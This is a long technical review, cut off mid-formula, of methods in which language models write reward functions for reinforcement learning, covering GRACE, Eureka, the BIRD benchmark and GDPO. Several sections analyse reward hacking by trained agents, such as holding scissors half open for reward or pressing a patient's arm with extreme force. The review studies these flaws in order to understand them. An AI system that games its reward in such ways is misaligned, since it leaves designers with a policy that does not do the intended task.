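Shehab and colleagues needed thousands of demonstrations to recover a small reward machine because their method assumed very little about the task. *GRACE*, a method Apple researchers published in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, can work from eight demonstrations. A language model writes the whole reward function in Python, including its structure and the reward amounts, so no engineer has to write a sketch first. The model's prior knowledge of the tasks people set, such as walking to a ball or setting a timer, makes up for the lack of data.

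### From first drafts to a trained agent

The method starts with trajectories from an expert and from an agent that acts at random. In the first phase, the language model reads some of these and writes an initial group of programs, which should give high rewards in the expert's states and low rewards elsewhere. The model can also select only the expert states that complete the task as positive examples. The expert's other states then count as negative examples, along with all of the random agent's states.

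The second phase is an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps the best ones. The language model receives a program, some of the states it scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them, and rewrites the program to correct the mistakes. One early program used the wrong code number for yellow and didn't recognise boxes, and ten iterations later the model had fixed both mistakes.

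In the third phase, an agent trains on the best program for a limited number of steps. Its trajectories are added to the negative examples, and the search resumes. If the agent collected rewards in a way the expert never did, the language model now receives those trajectories as examples of a mistake to fix. However, the agent's good runs are also treated as negative, so once the agent behaves like the expert, a program that gives it high rewards scores poorly.

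That score is the program's fitness. It uses the same discriminator as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with the program r in place of a neural network:

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

The fitness is never more than 0, and it is high when D, the estimated probability that a state came from the expert, is close to 1 for expert states and close to 0 for negative states. Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability 0.25. A program that gives 2 in expert states (D ≈ 0.97) and −3 in negative states (D ≈ 0.17) then has a fitness of about −0.03 − 0.18 = −0.21.

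The paper's results nevertheless go up to 1.0. The researchers explain that a fitness of 1.0 means every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative state. This is a different measure, which the plots call accuracy.

### Results on mazes, robots and phones

BabyAI is a set of grid-world tasks built on MiniGrid, each with a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". On 20 of these tasks, accuracy on unseen trajectories rose quickly with the number of demonstrations. According to *GRACE*, it averaged 0.59 with one expert trajectory, 0.81 with four and 1.00 with eight, using eight negative trajectories each time. The researchers then trained agents for 10 million steps. These are the success rates on some of the tasks:

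| Task | Sparse true reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

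In 16 of the 20 tasks, agents trained with GRACE's programs did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, and GAIL did not do better than GRACE on any task. But GAIL worked from pictures of the grid, while GRACE's programs used a table that gives the type and colour of every object, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether writing the reward as code made the difference.

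The three new tasks are the best test of whether the language model was relying on published code for BabyAI. Agents could hardly learn two of them even from the true reward. On the third, opening the door that matches the key, GRACE's agents succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward.

The second set of tasks uses simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Here the language model also wrote functions to compare each measurement between expert and negative states, and the method added new trajectories from the agent ten times. It took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. The table shows average returns under the benchmark's own reward, over five runs:

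| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. On Humanoid, both imitation methods scored at least 590 points higher than GRACE when they had 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe this robot. On Walker, GRACE's standard deviation was close to 600, so its differences from the methods with 200 demonstrations mean little. The paper doesn't report how many demonstrations GRACE used for the robots, so it is hard to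 judge how much data GRACE saved.

For the phone tasks, the researchers used 12 recordings of people setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks, keeping a fifth of them for testing. The negative examples were about 800 recordings from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. Agents trained in the AndroidWorld simulator had similar success rates with GRACE's rewards and with the true reward. But the published curves lie between 0.68 and 0.72, so the agents seem to have learned little from either reward.

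### Reading two learned programs

The program for setting a timer is over 200 lines long, but most of it extracts numbers from the screen. The rewards themselves are simple:

```
display shows the requested time  ->  100
otherwise, add up:
  timer tab selected              ->  0.2
  correct digits so far           ->  0.7 × (correct digits / digits requested)
```

Suppose the user asks for six hours, which the agent enters as 60000 (6 hours, 00 minutes, 00 seconds). The reward is 0.2 once the agent has opened the timer tab, 0.34 after it types the 6 and 0.76 after three zeros. The fourth zero completes the time and earns 100. A fifth zero would change the timer to 60 hours, which earns 0.9 because the program compares only the first five digits. That is more than the 0.76 the agent gets when it is one digit short. The negative examples came from other apps, so none of them exposed this flaw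 during the search.

The program also has a variable for remembering that the agent has succeeded, but no line sets it to true. A reader can find both flaws in a few minutes. They are fairly harmless, since 100 is so much larger than the other amounts.

The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is more surprising because it rewards moving forward, which nobody had told the language model the robot was supposed to do. The program refers to the robot's measurements only by number. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which presents another method that uses a language model to write rewards, lists what the numbers mean in the standard version of Hopper: 0 is the height of the torso, 1 is its angle and 5 is the forward speed. By that list, the program adds 3 to the reward per unit of forward speed and subtracts 1 per unit of backward speed.

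According to the comments on measurements 0 and 1, expert states usually have negative values and get a "strong bonus" for them. The code instead subtracts 1.25 from the reward for a value of −0.5 and only 1 for a value of +0.5, so anyone who checked the program by reading its comments would misunderstand it. If the comments describe the data correctly, these lines slightly favour the wrong states. Agents still did almost as well with this kind of program as with the true reward, probably because the reward for speed matters most.

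### A reward that separates well and pays for waiting

The paper shows how one BabyAI program changed over many generations of the search, which corrected the condition for success but left the reward amounts as they were. An early version gives 100 whenever the agent is next to the target object or the object has disappeared from view. The later version gives 100 only when the agent is facing the object. Both versions otherwise give 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object.

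Those amounts have a flaw. An agent that stands next to the ball without facing it earns 0.5 per step. The episode ends when the agent succeeds, or after 100 steps, and the discount factor is 0.999. From the square next to the ball, the returns are:

- face the ball at once: 100
- wait for 90 steps, then face it: 43 + 91 = 134

So the best policy is to stand beside the ball for almost the whole episode and turn towards it at the end. The reward for success would have to be at least 500 to remove the advantage of waiting. The agents may not have learned to wait, since one that still acts partly at random will soon face the ball by accident, but the success rate wouldn't show the delay if they had.

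Measuring accuracy can't reveal this problem. A success reward of 1.1, 100 or 500 is higher than every other reward, so all three versions separate the states perfectly. A program that gave d/(1 + d) in all other states would also separate them perfectly, even though it gives the agent more reward for moving away from the ball.

The fitness formula responds to reward amounts in an unhelpful way. With π = 0.25, a negative state contributes −1.61 to the average if its reward is 0, −2.03 if its reward is 0.5, and almost nothing if its reward is −10. When only completed tasks count as positive, the formula gives lower fitness to any program that rewards progress, and higher fitness to programs that heavily penalize every state on the way to the goal. The printed programs do reward progress, probably because the language model is prompted to identify "intermediate progress that should be rewarded".

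A program can separate states well and still train agents badly. When this happens, the researchers show the language model complete expert trajectories with the current reward for each state, and ask it to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. In the task of opening two doors, agents trained with the first program got stuck. With the rewritten program, they learned much faster and reached a much higher final success rate.

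This is good evidence that the amounts needed separate attention, but a rising reward isn't necessarily safe. On the way to the ball, the program above gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and finally 100. It meets the new requirement but still rewards the agent for waiting. If the designer used 1/(1 + d) as a potential and rewarded only changes in it, waiting would bring no reward.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why inverse reinforcement learning often returns rewards that are hard to learn from. Many methods compare the expert's total reward with the agent's, and potential-based bonuses cancel out of that comparison even when they would help the agent learn. Sapora and colleagues also found that rewards learned by GAIL-like methods often failed to train a new agent from scratch, even in the original environment. To address this, they search for a potential by measuring how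 quickly agents learn with it, which tests its usefulness directly but requires training many agents.

Even a classifier that is never wrong doesn't determine the rewards. Adversarial imitation methods convert the probability D into a reward, and there are several ways to do it:

| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
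| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

All three rank the states in the same order. But log D is always negative, so an agent may do best by ending the episode early, while −log(1 − D) is always positive and encourages the agent to keep the episode going. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better conversions. The model combines existing formulas into new ones, and the search keeps those that bring the agent's behaviour closest to the expert's. The language model writes only the rule for turning a classification into a reward amount, not a description of the task.

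*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training takes the agent into states that the data didn't cover. GRACE's third phase is meant to address this problem, but the researchers skipped it for BabyAI and the phone tasks because accuracy was already perfect. In the task with the matching key, the success rate was 0.35 even though accuracy was perfect.

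Missing examples can also hide errors in the structure. For the task with two doors, the language model often wrote programs that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. A final state with both doors open doesn't show that order. For the sorting task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever it dropped them. The researchers suggest adding a negative trajectory that shows the mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

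### What other methods assume

GRACE doesn't receive a separate task description, but in the BabyAI and phone experiments its programs read the agent's instruction, which describes the task fairly completely. Only the robot experiments required the language model to infer the goal from behaviour alone.

Other methods give the language model more information. Chen and colleagues have the model write only the features. They give it the environment's code, a description of the task and a picture of the demonstration. For walking robots, the picture shows successive poses. *Video2Reward* (2024) extracts a legged robot's movements from a video and has a language model write the reward. It then trains the robot, compares the result with the video and revises the code. It scored over 37.6% higher than earlier methods based on language models. *Masked IRL* uses a language model to work out from an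 instruction which details of a demonstration matter, but doesn't produce code.

Sun and colleagues address the amounts more directly than GRACE does, because they judge a program by its total reward over whole trajectories. They start with a task description, one expert trajectory and a set of recorded trajectories of unknown quality. The language model writes five programs, and each gets a score:

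score = ½ × (share of recorded trajectories that return no more than the expert's) + ½ × (share of noisy copies of the expert's trajectory that return less)

The comparison uses 10,000 noisy copies and a tolerance of 1%. The language model then compares the best program with the worst and writes five improved ones. This kind of score could reveal the flaw in the BabyAI program. Without discounting, a direct walk to the ball from four squares away earns a return of about 101, while a run that waits beside the ball for 90 steps earns about 146. The program would score lower if the recorded trajectories included such a run.

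The method chooses a program without training an agent, and one round of improvement for a MuJoCo task uses only about 88,000 tokens, including those for the initial programs. Agents trained on the resulting rewards scored a total of 724.8 across nine sets of robot data, compared with 692.4 for the benchmark's true reward and 713.3 for SEABO, a method that rewards similarity to the expert. However, the task description for Hopper already calls for a reward for moving forward and a penalty for moving backward. Sun and colleagues also used the trajectory with the highest true return as the expert trajectory, so the method isn't entirely independent of the true reward.

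More rounds of improvement did not keep helping:

| Rounds of improvement | Total score of trained agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 686.4 |
| 1 | 724.8 |
| 2 | 719.1 |
| 3 | 700.0 |

The method keeps every program and returns the one that ranks trajectories best, so the ranking score never falls from one round to the next. The agents' total score nevertheless fell after the first round, from 724.8 to 700.0. This drop is about three times its standard error across training runs, although Sun and colleagues generated the programs only once. They suggest that further rounds may encourage reward hacking. With no rounds or with three, the total would have been below SEABO's.

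Sun and colleagues also set the reward amounts partly by hand. Before training, they rescaled each program's rewards to a fixed range, normally 0 to 2 for the walking robots and −2 to 0 for mazes and robot hands. The positive range suits a robot that should stay upright, and the negative range suits one that should leave a maze quickly. They adjusted the range for a few tasks to get better results.

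## Reward code written by language models and revised after training

Unlike GRACE, which works from recorded behaviour, a larger group of methods starts from a written description of the task. These methods train agents on the resulting reward code, then have a language model revise the code based on how the agents performed. Two papers established this approach. *Text2Reward* (2023) generates code that rewards intermediate steps as well as success. It uses code because people can read it, and because code can use named variables and doesn't have to interpret images. *Eureka* (2023) automated the revisions. It notes that a language model's first attempt may not run, or may run but train a poor agent.

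### Five stages and a separate score

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, divides the process into five stages:

1. A language model reads the task description, and often the environment's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python.
2. Software checks that the code runs. Some methods also check whether a candidate ranks successful trajectories above failed ones.
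3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. The method scores the trained policies.
5. It keeps one or more candidates, and the language model revises them in the light of the results.

This is the same trial and error that people carry out by hand, but with dozens of agents per search.

The loop trains a policy with each candidate reward and needs a separate score to decide which reward was best. Most environments come with a hand-written reward function, called the reference reward, which the language model doesn't see. "Supervised" methods rank candidates by the task's success rate or by how much reference reward their policies collect. "Unsupervised" methods use a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to judge how well the agent did. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement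 learning control tasks* that Eureka refines rewards automatically but still depends on a person to define good performance.

### Eight rewards for pressing a button

*A Bird's-Eye View* follows one round of Eureka on a task in which a simulated robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks. Each was then used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of its attempts, and the worst never pressed it.

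Eureka kept the best reward and discarded the other seven. It then gave the language model a summary of how each component of that reward, such as those for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, had changed during training. The language model used this summary to revise the reward.

Some of the gap between 0% and 89% may be luck, since each reward trained only one policy, but the checks before training did not predict it. The same researchers tried a stricter check on four other robot-arm tasks, testing whether each candidate gave more reward to a scripted expert than to a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. GRACE's accuracy measure had the same weakness.

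### Six methods under the same conditions

Many later papers changed one or more of the five stages and reported better results than Eureka. They used different language models, training algorithms and tasks, so it was hard to tell which changes mattered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which describes each method as a list of settings for one shared program. It implements 14 published methods. The researchers compared six of them on 21 robot-control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward:

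| Method | How it revises rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | keeps the best candidate and rewrites it |
| REvolve | keeps several populations of rewards, and alters or combines their members |
| RF-Agent | builds a tree of revisions and returns to promising branches |
| R\* | moves components between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | writes one reward per round and tests it on stored trajectories before training |
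| RDA | has a vision-language model rate images of each sub-task |

Every search trained 40 policies (eight candidates in each of five rounds), except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid robot. None of the other methods was consistently better than another, although R\* and RF-Agent had both outperformed earlier methods in their own papers. The researchers reduced the number of candidates or rounds for several methods to equalise the budgets, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. They also tested an automated version of REvolve, whereas the original, from *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025), uses human feedback to guide the search.

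The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

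With 30 tests, one of these four could easily be a false positive, and none of them concerns how to write a reward or set its amounts. Giving the language model tips on reward engineering did not clearly help, and neither did feedback on individual components, which is a central part of Eureka.

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks. They arrived at ERA-U, which combines a few simple choices and raised the success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 32). ERA-S, a version that ranks candidates by reference reward, came first across all 21 tasks, and ERA-U came second. The order stayed the same when they left out every task used during development.

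A single search can still turn out badly. Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka and their own method ten times each on five tasks. On every task, both methods did worse on average than the simulator's original reward, although the best of the ten runs sometimes beat it. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and stronger models are probably more reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *MLREF*, found that replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut performance on three tasks to 41% of its previous level.

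### Weighted sums and later rounds

According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of the reward functions are weighted sums. For the button, the general form would be

reward = w₁ × reach + w₂ × press + w₃ × centre

The researchers found that extra rounds brought diminishing returns. They think this is because later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients and seldom change the structure much.

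As further evidence, they measured how far the best reward of each round was from the reference reward. They used the EPIC distance, which removes the effect of any potential-based bonuses and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate over a sample of steps. Two rewards at distance 0 have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were 0.65 away.

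Over five rounds, the average distance from the reference reward rose slightly for every method. Across 40 combinations of method and task, it rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one. Rewards closer to the reference didn't train better policies (the correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08).

This shows that revision doesn't bring a reward closer to the hand-written one, but it is only indirect evidence that revision mainly changes coefficients. A reward could gain an entirely new structure and remain just as far from the hand-written one. A more direct test would count the terms that each revision adds, removes or rescales.

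The distance may also have predicted so little because the sampled steps came from policies that could already do the task. The measure therefore mostly leaves out the situations in which a policy early in training gets stuck. Two rewards that agree when the arm is pressing the button can still disagree when it is waving around above the table.

Revision helps on harder tasks. When the researchers limited Eureka to 16 candidate reward functions, it did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks where the language model also had to choose what the agent observes. In a grid world where the agent had to place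 one object beside another, 30 independent attempts had an average success rate of 2.1%, and even the best fell far short of the 97% achieved with revision.

Jaswal and colleagues also describe a useful structural change to the reward for a four-legged robot that had to return to its position after being pushed. An early version scaled the reward for returning by how upright the robot was, so a robot that was still learning to stand learned nothing about where to go. A later version removed this scaling, and success rose from 32% to 55%. The later version also gave the robot better information about its position, so the change in reward may not account for all of the improvement.

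In other tasks, revising the reward alone was not enough. When Jaswal and colleagues let the language model change only the reward, the agent in the object-placing task succeeded 19% of the time. When the model changed only what the agent observed, the agent succeeded about 99% of the time.

### Tuning the amounts separately

If most revisions only change coefficients, a language model may not be the best tool for making them. Several methods therefore treat structure and coefficients as separate problems. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model but gives it separate instructions for adding or removing a component and for adjusting the coefficients. Another instruction is to write a reward structured differently from earlier ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

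Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*\*, go further and fit the numbers to data. The language model writes several critic programs, each of which compares short segments of recorded trajectories. The critics vote, and the method keeps only the comparisons on which they largely agree. It then adjusts the amounts until the reward makes the same choices, using the formula

chance that A is better than B = exp(total for A) / (exp(total for A) + exp(total for B))

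Suppose a reward sums the arm's closeness to the button and adds w for pressing it. In one segment the arm hovers near the button and scores 8 for closeness. In another it scores only 5 for closeness but presses the button, which the critics prefer. With w = 1 the totals are 8 and 6, and the formula gives the second segment a 12% chance of being better. With w = 5 the totals are 8 and 10, and the chance is 88%. Fitting therefore raises w, without training another agent.

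A language model also generates the critics, so they may all misunderstand the task in the same way. Voting removes mistakes that only one critic makes, but not a misunderstanding they all share. Li and colleagues report that R\* outperformed strong earlier methods and hand-written rewards, but in the BIRD comparison it had no consistent advantage over Eureka.

Liu and colleagues keep a pool of named components and build each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. The evidence for a weight is half the language model's opinion and half the correlation, during training, between the reward from that component and the agent's performance. The correlation takes little computation but can be misleading. For example, a bonus for staying upright will rise as a robot learns to walk, whether or not the bonus helped it learn.

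This method had an average normalised score of 3.29 on seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten manipulation tasks it averaged 0.71, against 0.65 for RF-Agent and 0.66 for Eureka, but it came first on only two of the ten. When Liu and colleagues let the language model set the weights alone, performance on three tasks fell to an average of 64% of the full method's. Most of that loss came from one block-stacking task, where the score dropped from 0.31 to 0.04. The full method's own results varied widely there (a standard deviation of 0.24), so the benefit of better weights is uncertain.

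Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, provide a cleaner test because they fixed the structure completely. A racing car's reward had four components, for speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. OpenAI's o3 model and a human expert each set the four weights over six rounds. Neither saw the car drive. They received only summary statistics, such as the share of laps that ended off the road. The table shows how often the car completed a lap:

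| Round | Weights from o3 | Weights from the expert | Expert's off-road penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

(The paper's appendix repeats the expert's round 2 results for round 3, so that row is less certain.)

The language model found usable weights after only one round of feedback. The expert eventually did better, but then doubled the off-road penalty and lost most of the gain. After that change, more than half of the attempts ran out of time, which suggests that many cars drove too slowly or barely moved, like the driving agents that learned to stay parked.

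Each round trained five agents and tested each on 50 attempts. For the last round, the reported average of 13 completed laps and standard deviation of 21.68 fit only one set of results: 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0. The larger penalty made training unreliable but did not rule out good driving, since one agent completed every lap with the same reward that left three others unable to complete any.

This comparison used one expert and one run of the language model, so it is weak evidence about which is better at tuning. It does show the value of keeping the best reward from any round, as Eureka does, because the expert's result would then have been 93.6%.

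### Failed learning and reward hacking

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, measured how often generated rewards go wrong on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. They tested two methods, Eureka and URDP. URDP has a language model revise the reward's structure and uses Bayesian optimisation to tune its numbers.

| | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Failed learning: reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
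| Reward hacking: high reward, but the agent fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

URDP's lower rates are what one would expect if tuning the amounts separately helps, but the two methods differ in other ways as well.

In one case of failed learning, two hands had to lift a pot, and the language model included a reward for the pot's upward speed. That speed changes abruptly whenever the hands touch or lose the pot, and the agent never learned to lift it. In a case of reward hacking, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The language model's code gave a reward for having the scissors open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected the reward without finishing the task. The BabyAI program that rewarded an agent for waiting beside the ball had the same kind of flaw.

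Yang and colleagues argue that language models choose reward components that sound related to the task, whether or not they contribute to success. To find out which ones do, they trained agents on 14 of the tasks with many weightings of the components. They used the results to build a map of which quantities affect success, and told the language model to leave out the rest. On the six remaining tasks, the resulting rewards, without any revision, led to an average success rate of 0.85. When the language model wrote the map itself, without the training results, the rate was 0.09.

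Failure rates like Eureka's include candidates that the search later discards, which makes them less alarming. A reward that agents exploit without doing the task gets a low success rate, so Eureka discards it and the harm is mostly wasted training. This protection depends entirely on the score. If a policy can get a high score without doing what the designer wanted, the search will select the rewards that produce such policies.

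### High scores for unintended behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used two of its own researchers as raters. They watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated whether the agent completed the task and, except on the simplest robots, whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they would have expected. Two raters are very few, and both knew the purpose of the study.

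The clearest failures came from a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the humanoid flailed its way forward and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm had caused this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

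The fault therefore lies in the reference reward. It multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, so a robot can't fully make up for a fall by moving faster. But none of these terms requires the robot to take steps or face the way it is going. Changing the reward amounts would not fix this, because the requirement is missing from the reward's structure. Most of the supervised methods ranked their candidates by this reward, so they favored rewards that produced high-scoring policies, even if the robot didn't take steps or face the way it was going.

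Another case came from Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot arm helps a patient. A policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Here the reference reward does include terms for contact force, so the reward amounts may be wrong. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a brief spike in force may reduce the total reward very little, as a crash does under most of the driving rewards.

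Across all the tasks, the raters scored 75 clips highly for completion, and only 11 of these (15%) low for naturalness. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible.

Scoring with a vision-language model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Human ratings of completion correlated strongly with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly on Assistax (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26), partly because force and speed are hard to see in a video. For policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the score by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. Some of the model's differing ratings may be correct, since the benchmark score is sometimes wrong. But the model also rated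 clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips.

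## Replacing weights with conditions and priorities

Some designers try to make the weights in a sum of rewards matter less instead of tuning them. They give one reward only if the agent has earned another, as some hand-written sketches do, or they rank the objectives so that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. The most detailed tests of these methods come from training language models, where designers often combine several programmed rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

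### Adding rewards before comparing answers

GRPO uses a group's average reward and standard deviation to score its answers, and designers with several rewards usually add them up first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can erase differences between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short:

- totals of 0 and 1: the standard deviation is 0.71, so the scores are −0.71 and 0.71
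- totals of 0 and 2: the standard deviation is 1.41, so the scores are again −0.71 and 0.71

The better answer in each group gets the same score, even though it meets both objectives in the second group and only one in the first. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately and then adds the scores. The first group's scores stay at −0.71 and 0.71 because only one reward varies, while the second group's become −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the scores across all the questions in a batch.

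Separate normalisation can also change which answer comes first. Here is a group of four:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Score, adding first | Score, normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

Answer C is wrong but gets the highest score, because short answers are rarer than correct ones in this group. If correct answers were rarer, a correct answer would score highest. The method therefore prioritises whichever property is rarer in the group, even when another matters more.

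Some differences between answers still disappear under GDPO. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The answers' GDPO scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights, each answer's scores add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO preserves the difference.

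GDPO nevertheless did better. On a task that required calling software tools in a set format, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, averaged over five training runs. Its format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation failed because the model never learned the format. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared the two ways of normalising with other rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and then gradually fell when the rewards were added first.

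### A smaller weight or a condition

Liu and colleagues then asked how to make correctness the priority. They trained a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Staying within the limit is much easier to learn than answering correctly. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness dipped.

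The obvious remedy is to lower the weight on length. The alternative is to pay the length reward only when the answer is also correct. These are the GDPO results on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

| Weight on length | Accuracy, any short answer paid | Too long | Accuracy, only correct short answers paid | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
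| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. Cutting the weight to a quarter raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while adding the condition at full weight raised it by 4.6. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is less than one and a half problems. But average accuracy over five sets of problems was also higher with the condition, at 70.4% to 71.2%, than without it, at 68.6% to 69.3%.

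In GRPO, a smaller weight on the length reward may not help because, if every answer to a hard question is wrong, the rewards differ only by length and normalisation cancels the weight. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, the wrong answers all earn zero and the group has no effect on training. This explanation doesn't apply to GDPO, which applies its weights after normalising each reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model tends to optimise the easier reward whatever the weights.

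The weight still mattered after the condition was added. With GRPO and a weight of 1, average accuracy was 68.3% with or without the condition. It rose to 70.6% only with both the condition and a lower weight of 0.25. With GDPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 more than doubled the share of AIME answers that were too long, and lowering it further hardly changed that share.

Other researchers report similar benefits. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent for which a plain sum of rewards failed. The fix was to multiply the secondary rewards by a gate that is near zero when the answer is wrong. *H²R* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding intermediate steps in maths. Accuracy was 45.65% when only correct answers could earn this reward, 41.30% with a softer condition and 39.13% with no condition. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the highest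 and lowest scores may differ by only three problems.

### What conditions leave to the designer

A condition can make a reward sparse again. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 1% of the time and writes 16 answers to each question, as in the maths experiments of Liu and colleagues. About 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶) then contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from either the correctness reward or the conditional length reward. With an unconditional length reward, it would still have learned to be brief. In their programming experiments, the length reward required a program to pass every test, which is even rarer on hard problems.

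The conditional reward is also zero for a wrong answer of any length, so the model has no incentive to keep wrong answers short. Someone who pays for each token may prefer a model that stops early on problems it can't solve.

The remaining amounts can still go wrong. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* has the reward

F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (grounding + cost + redundancy + action penalty)

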